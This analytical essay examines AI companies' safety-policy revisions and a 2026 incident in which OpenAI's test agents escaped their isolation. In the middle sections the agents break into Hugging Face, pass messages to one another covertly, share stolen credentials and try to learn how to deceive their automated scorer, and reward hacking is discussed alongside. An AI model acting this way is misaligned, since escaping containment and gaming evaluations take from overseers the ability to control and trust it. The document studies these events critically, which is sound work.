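- Production pressure: competition between companies, and between the US and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle.
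- False assurance from prior success: each model that a company releases without disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next.
- Structural secrecy: safety teams, product teams and leaders work separately, so warnings may not reach the people who decide.
- Erosion of independent oversight: the companies define, run and enforce their own tests.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Barkett and colleagues write that people arguing for caution now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite in support were published between 2014 and 2018, before any company had a safety framework, so they aren't evidence of how companies make decisions under those frameworks. The public resignations of safety researchers such as Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, are better evidence, though people who resign in protest aren't a representative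 sample of staff. The point about oversight is the strongest. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI companies have even more control over their own tests.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness in their argument, which is that the same resignations and policy revisions also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They write that "consistency is not proof" and propose a test to distinguish learning from normalizing deviance. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen their thresholds. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to competitors should become more entrenched.

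They leave the test for future work, and it has two problems. First, competitive events are so frequent that a revision can easily fall near one by chance. If rivals released a notable model every month, any revision would fall within about two weeks of a release. Second, "qualifying" a threshold can mean loosening it. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence, and the content of each change and the company's reason for it matter more.

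### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, and its changelog gives reasons for most of the changes. In the table, "ASL-3" means a set of security and deployment safeguards for more dangerous models.

| Version | Main changes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | first version | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | added a threshold for AI research; reduced the autonomous replication threshold to a checkpoint; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three; dropped prespecified tests | frequent testing crowded out better testing; fixed tests could miss new risks; the replication abilities did not warrant ASL-3 |
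| 2.1, March 2025 | added a weapons threshold; split the AI research threshold in two; stopped promising to define the next level's tests in advance | capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | the dangers at that level did not depend much on such theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | gave up the promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever rivals did; added regular risk reports and public safety goals | one company pausing alone could leave the world less safe |
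| 3.1, April 2026 | reworded the AI research threshold; noted that it might pause in other cases too | to match its original intent |
| 3.2, April 2026 | let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | none in the changelog |
| 3.3, May 2026 | revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | to track the danger more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | narrowed the AI research threshold; limited who must see unredacted reports; required disclosure of redactions | the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize"; some information was too sensitive to share widely |

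Version 2.0 seems mostly to reflect what Anthropic learned from trying to follow the first version, which led it to tighten some rules and loosen others. Version 2.2 is harder to defend because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Its argument about insiders may be right, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in believing it, since it was about to have to meet the requirement it relaxed.

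Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy fits the prediction about competition best, because the company loosened its central rule in response to competition before competition had forced it to choose whether to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In October 2024, in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still described keeping "risks below acceptable levels" as a core commitment. In 2026 it dropped its unilateral promise to pause because rivals might not do the same, though it acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen."

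The change was less of a reversal than it appears. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post its author wrote in a personal capacity, points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The change also doesn't quite match Vaughan's account of a slow drift that nobody notices. NASA's engineers believed they were still meeting a proper standard, whereas Anthropic announced that it was giving one up and explained why. That is closer to what Vaughan calls the culture of production, in which people openly trade safety against other goals.

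### OpenAI's revisions and the August pause

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, the company scored models from low to critical and could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below. The April 2025 revision removed the lower levels and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described these changes as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and a stronger requirement.

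The same revision added a clause saying that OpenAI might change its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protections, according to the news story *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, Barkett and colleagues associate this kind of provision with normalization, and OpenAI adopted it ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0.

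The next change came from new legal requirements rather than from learning or competition. When OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026, it said the purpose was to explain how its practices aligned with those requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). Barkett and colleagues' test has no category for revisions that follow a new law.

The events of August 2026 are the best evidence against normalization. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI gave two reasons, both new safety information: its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July and the early test results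 for Astra.

OpenAI also began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. Monitoring had not previously covered every training run with tools. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A company that was only redefining its problems as normal would be unlikely to pay that much.

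But this learning followed a break-in, when the pressure to act was strongest. Vaughan's theory is mainly about periods when nothing goes wrong and precautions start to seem burdensome. OpenAI said it would write the new safeguards into its Preparedness Framework. Whether it keeps them through a year without a break-in will be a better test of what it learned than their adoption in August.

### A judgment checked from outside

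Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because it contains a number. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, making overall progress ninefold. Doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

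In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version, where, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

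METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low. But METR found that the report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic had narrowed its definition of the research threshold only a week before July 15. Under the new wording, AI that only kept progress from slowing would not count, however much it contributed. METR (2026) had already objected in May, when it judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

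Doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than doubling researchers' productivity, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI does not speed up in the same way, so she estimates that researchers would have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. Because they also need computing power for experiments, her simple model squares that figure, which means their labor would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

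At that point Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The policy's wording allows this, and it also let Anthropic accept the conclusion without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

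The disagreement was partly about interpretation. METR's reviewers write in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations." Other researchers can't easily offer their own interpretations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an October review of a different section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it removed nothing. Barkett and colleagues recommend something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates independently of the aviation industry and publishes its findings in full.

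Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Version 3.4 requires it to delay development in only two situations, and only until its safeguards are good enough. The first is when it has clear evidence that it leads every competitor. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk.

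## How insiders, outside experts and the public read the same AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal software service, and then a way to reach the internet through it. The break-in did little damage, so people have argued more about what the incident was an example of than about the harm.

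### What OpenAI's staff saw

In August, OpenAI published a technical report that dates the main warnings and its staff's responses.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| around May 26 | an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | no action recorded |
| June 27 | a security alert, which responders traced to the hacking test and its message board | on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
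| July 5 | agents had taken administrator control of the internal service | shut it down, rebuilt it with tighter limits and reported the flaw to its maker |
| July 7 | no new warning recorded | resumed the hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | nothing |
| July 19 | a security alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | stopped the tests and, a day later, found the link to Hugging Face |

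OpenAI found the break-in partly by luck. Agents triggered the alert on July 19 by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced a breach three days earlier, and OpenAI had contacted it as a worried customer.

The June 27 decision looks a lot like the five steps Vaughan found at NASA, from a signal of danger to official acceptance. The agents were supposed to be isolated, and responders faced a clear departure from that original standard but let the run continue. NASA's acceptance, however, went up through four levels of review and produced signed documents, while OpenAI's seems to have been advice from whoever was on call.

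The July 5 response fits less well. Staff took the problem seriously and shut the service down. Because they classified the problem as a software flaw, their remedy was to repair the service. The repair was competent for a software flaw, but it did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for a way out, and the agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart. OpenAI later wrote that such behavior does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories."

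The two cases also differed in timing. NASA's work group had several years of safe returns to confirm its belief that the joint was acceptable. OpenAI's staff had less than eight weeks between the first observation and the July 19 alert, and only two or three occasions to decide anything, so a shared belief had little time to form.

Structural secrecy explains more of the OpenAI incident than normalization does. Responders knew about the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" on July 5 and 6 to the leaders responsible for incident response. The people who reviewed the boosters at NASA mostly knew about the damage and misjudged it, whereas OpenAI's leaders lacked a fact that their own staff had already found. This supports Barkett and colleagues' warning that information may not reach the people who decide, but gives weaker support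 to their broader claim about normalization.

Reward hacking, in which models cheat on their tasks when cheating earns a reward, is a better candidate for normalization. AI researchers have known about it for years. OpenAI describes it as common to all current leading models and says it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has found. Its staff reviewed the training records and found that cheating had increased during the runs that produced the main model in the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Researchers who see cheating every week may come to treat it as a nuisance, much as NASA's engineers came to treat O-ring erosion. But researchers can know that a problem is common without accepting it, and OpenAI was trying to reduce reward hacking.

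OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The allowance for hindsight is partly fair, because a company that tests hacking ability probably gets many alerts that look like hacking. Without knowing how many turned out to be harmless, an outsider can't say how much this one should have stood out. But responders didn't need hindsight to know that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, because they had established that on the day.

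### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behavior. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

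They also disagree with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online." Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had obtained the answers honestly. This account is more worrying because it means the agents were preparing to deceive the kind of check developers depend on to find out what their models do. It also has better support, because the investigators read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, though they relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyze them.

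The investigation's limits matter for anyone applying Vaughan's theory. OpenAI set the period it covered. OpenAI's own handling of the incident was out of scope, so the account of who knew what in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

METR took no payment, apart from about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for the work. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and they say this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission shows that the wording of a finding can depend on investigators' relationships with companies as well as on evidence. One reader, commenting on the version of *Brief independent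 investigation of agents’ behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that US accident investigators have.

### One incident, several dangers

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe two camps and place themselves between them. They argue more generally that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that people should manage its risks one by one. In the table, control means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

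| Who | What they count as the danger | Whom they hold responsible | What they propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood investigators | agents working together to deceive the system that scores them | OpenAI's handling was outside their investigation | independent investigations of root causes |
| Many AI safety researchers | misaligned agents that become more capable and learn to reason covertly | mostly the industry as a whole | better alignment and slower development |
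| Many security specialists | companies that neglect basic precautions | OpenAI | established security practice |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | specific harms, above all automated hacking | AI companies, which should be liable for their agents | research on control, usable tools and standards for how companies organize safety |

The security specialists have a strong case about this incident. Many of OpenAI's research tasks shared a single credential for the internal service, and nobody stopped the run at the first alarm. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the setup and instructions it uses in its commercial products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the break-in.

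A hundredfold reduction still may not be enough. It would leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others to use. The agents also exploited flaws that nobody had known about, so "basic precautions" are an incomplete answer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside investigators think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that control is an unsolved problem, so they differ from the safety researchers mainly in wanting to spend additional money on control, while many safety researchers would spend it on alignment.

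Safety researchers also read the incident differently from one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, who called it invalid to conclude that current alignment techniques don't work. He suspected that OpenAI had not given some of the models any alignment training, and worried that people on his own side would overclaim and later look foolish. Beth Barnes of METR praised OpenAI for testing dangerous abilities without the usual refusals, which is risky for the company but useful to everyone else.

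Commentators disagree more deeply about how much comfort to take from the small amount of damage. Kapoor and Narayanan think the incident supports their view that problems will become visible early, because the agents' behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Astral Codex Ten compares people who feel reassured to someone who meets the light rain at the edge of a hurricane and decides that hurricanes are mild.

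One incident can't settle this, but it exposes a weakness in the reassuring view. The agents left plenty of traces, and OpenAI still failed to notice the attack for a week. Early warnings help only if somebody is looking and has the authority to act, which is presumably why Kapoor and Narayanan emphasize organizational standards so heavily. They also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

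Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million towards cyber defenses. The company also stressed that leading closed models had refused to help it respond to the attack, while a Chinese model that anyone can download had helped. Astral Codex Ten points out that this model analyzed the records after the attack and did not stop anything. Hugging Face's business benefits when people use open models, so it had a reason to notice this difference. Douglas would have expected that, though the refusals did happen and were a real problem for a company under attack.

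### A slowdown from the center

Douglas and Wildavsky expected the center to answer alarm with calm comparisons of costs and benefits, and the border to warn of irreversible disaster. The first reactions at OpenAI did not fit this pattern well. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll, who wrote that if the incident did not convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, "I don't know what will." Carroll sounded more alarmed than Shlegeris, who works for a nonprofit.

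On September 12, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over "the entire internet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also refused to treat the incident as one company's failure, since milder versions had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

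His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

One explanation is that Amodei means what he says about AI risk. He worked on the subject as early as 2016, before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent the concern to sell its products. He has also accepted delays to Anthropic's work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies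 are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and already had the practices they would be required to adopt. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, since they would either earn industry salaries or soon apply for industry jobs. Banks also have on-site supervisors, but the government puts them there and can impose fines.

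Karpf's criticism of the plan is stronger than his explanation of the motive. A slowdown can help a leading company keep its lead, and it can give a company that is behind time to catch up. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as also saying it was "a good time to slow down." If commercial interest predicts the same statement from both companies, the statement is weak evidence about commercial interest. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, and six weeks is a real sacrifice but a modest one for a company that says the danger could be catastrophic within a year.

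Jensen Huang is the clearest sign that the center is divided. He runs Nvidia, a well-established company that sells the industry most of its chips. Huang has suggested that the alarm over AI hacking also serves as a sales pitch (Hsiao, 2026, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*). At a conference days after Amodei's essay, he said that no new laws were needed and urged people to run as fast as they could (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He has a financial interest too, since a slowdown could reduce demand for chips.

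The companies are also divided internally. Before Amodei's essay, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Amodei's essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

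In 2026, the center and the border share much of the alarm about AI but differ over the remedy, so it is wrong to say simply that the center is complacent and the border alarmed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes audits, evaluators and speed limits, all of which existing companies and governments could run. Douglas and Wildavsky would expect roughly this disagreement over the remedy. But they claimed to explain which dangers people fear, and Amodei is a counterexample because he belongs to the center and shares much of the border's alarm.

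### How the public reacted

Kapoor and Narayanan call the wider reaction to the incidents fierce, even though the harm was relatively small. They report that people in technology outside AI mostly blamed ineptitude and negligence at the AI companies, much as the security specialists did. This fits Douglas's argument about blame well, since a company that lets its agents escape is easier to accuse than a general tendency of AI models. But people may also have reacted strongly because they took the incidents as a sign of worse to come, and that explanation doesn't depend on a theory of blame.

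Protesters are the closest thing to a border group in this dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten, they marched on the headquarters of major AI companies to demand that each chief executive formally promise to pause if everyone else did. Some executives had already hinted at something similar, so the marchers were partly asking the center to commit publicly to a view it already leaned toward.

People who march or comment online are not a representative sample, so their anger doesn't show what most people think or how far fear of AI depends on worldview. In surveys about other hazards, Sjöberg and, separately, Brenot and colleagues found that worldview explained less than 10% of the variance in perceived risk.

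That share could change as the dispute goes on. In the nanotechnology experiment that Kahan describes, the views of people with opposed worldviews diverged only after they received information. Something similar could happen with AI if political parties adopt opposing policies and people learn which position their side holds.
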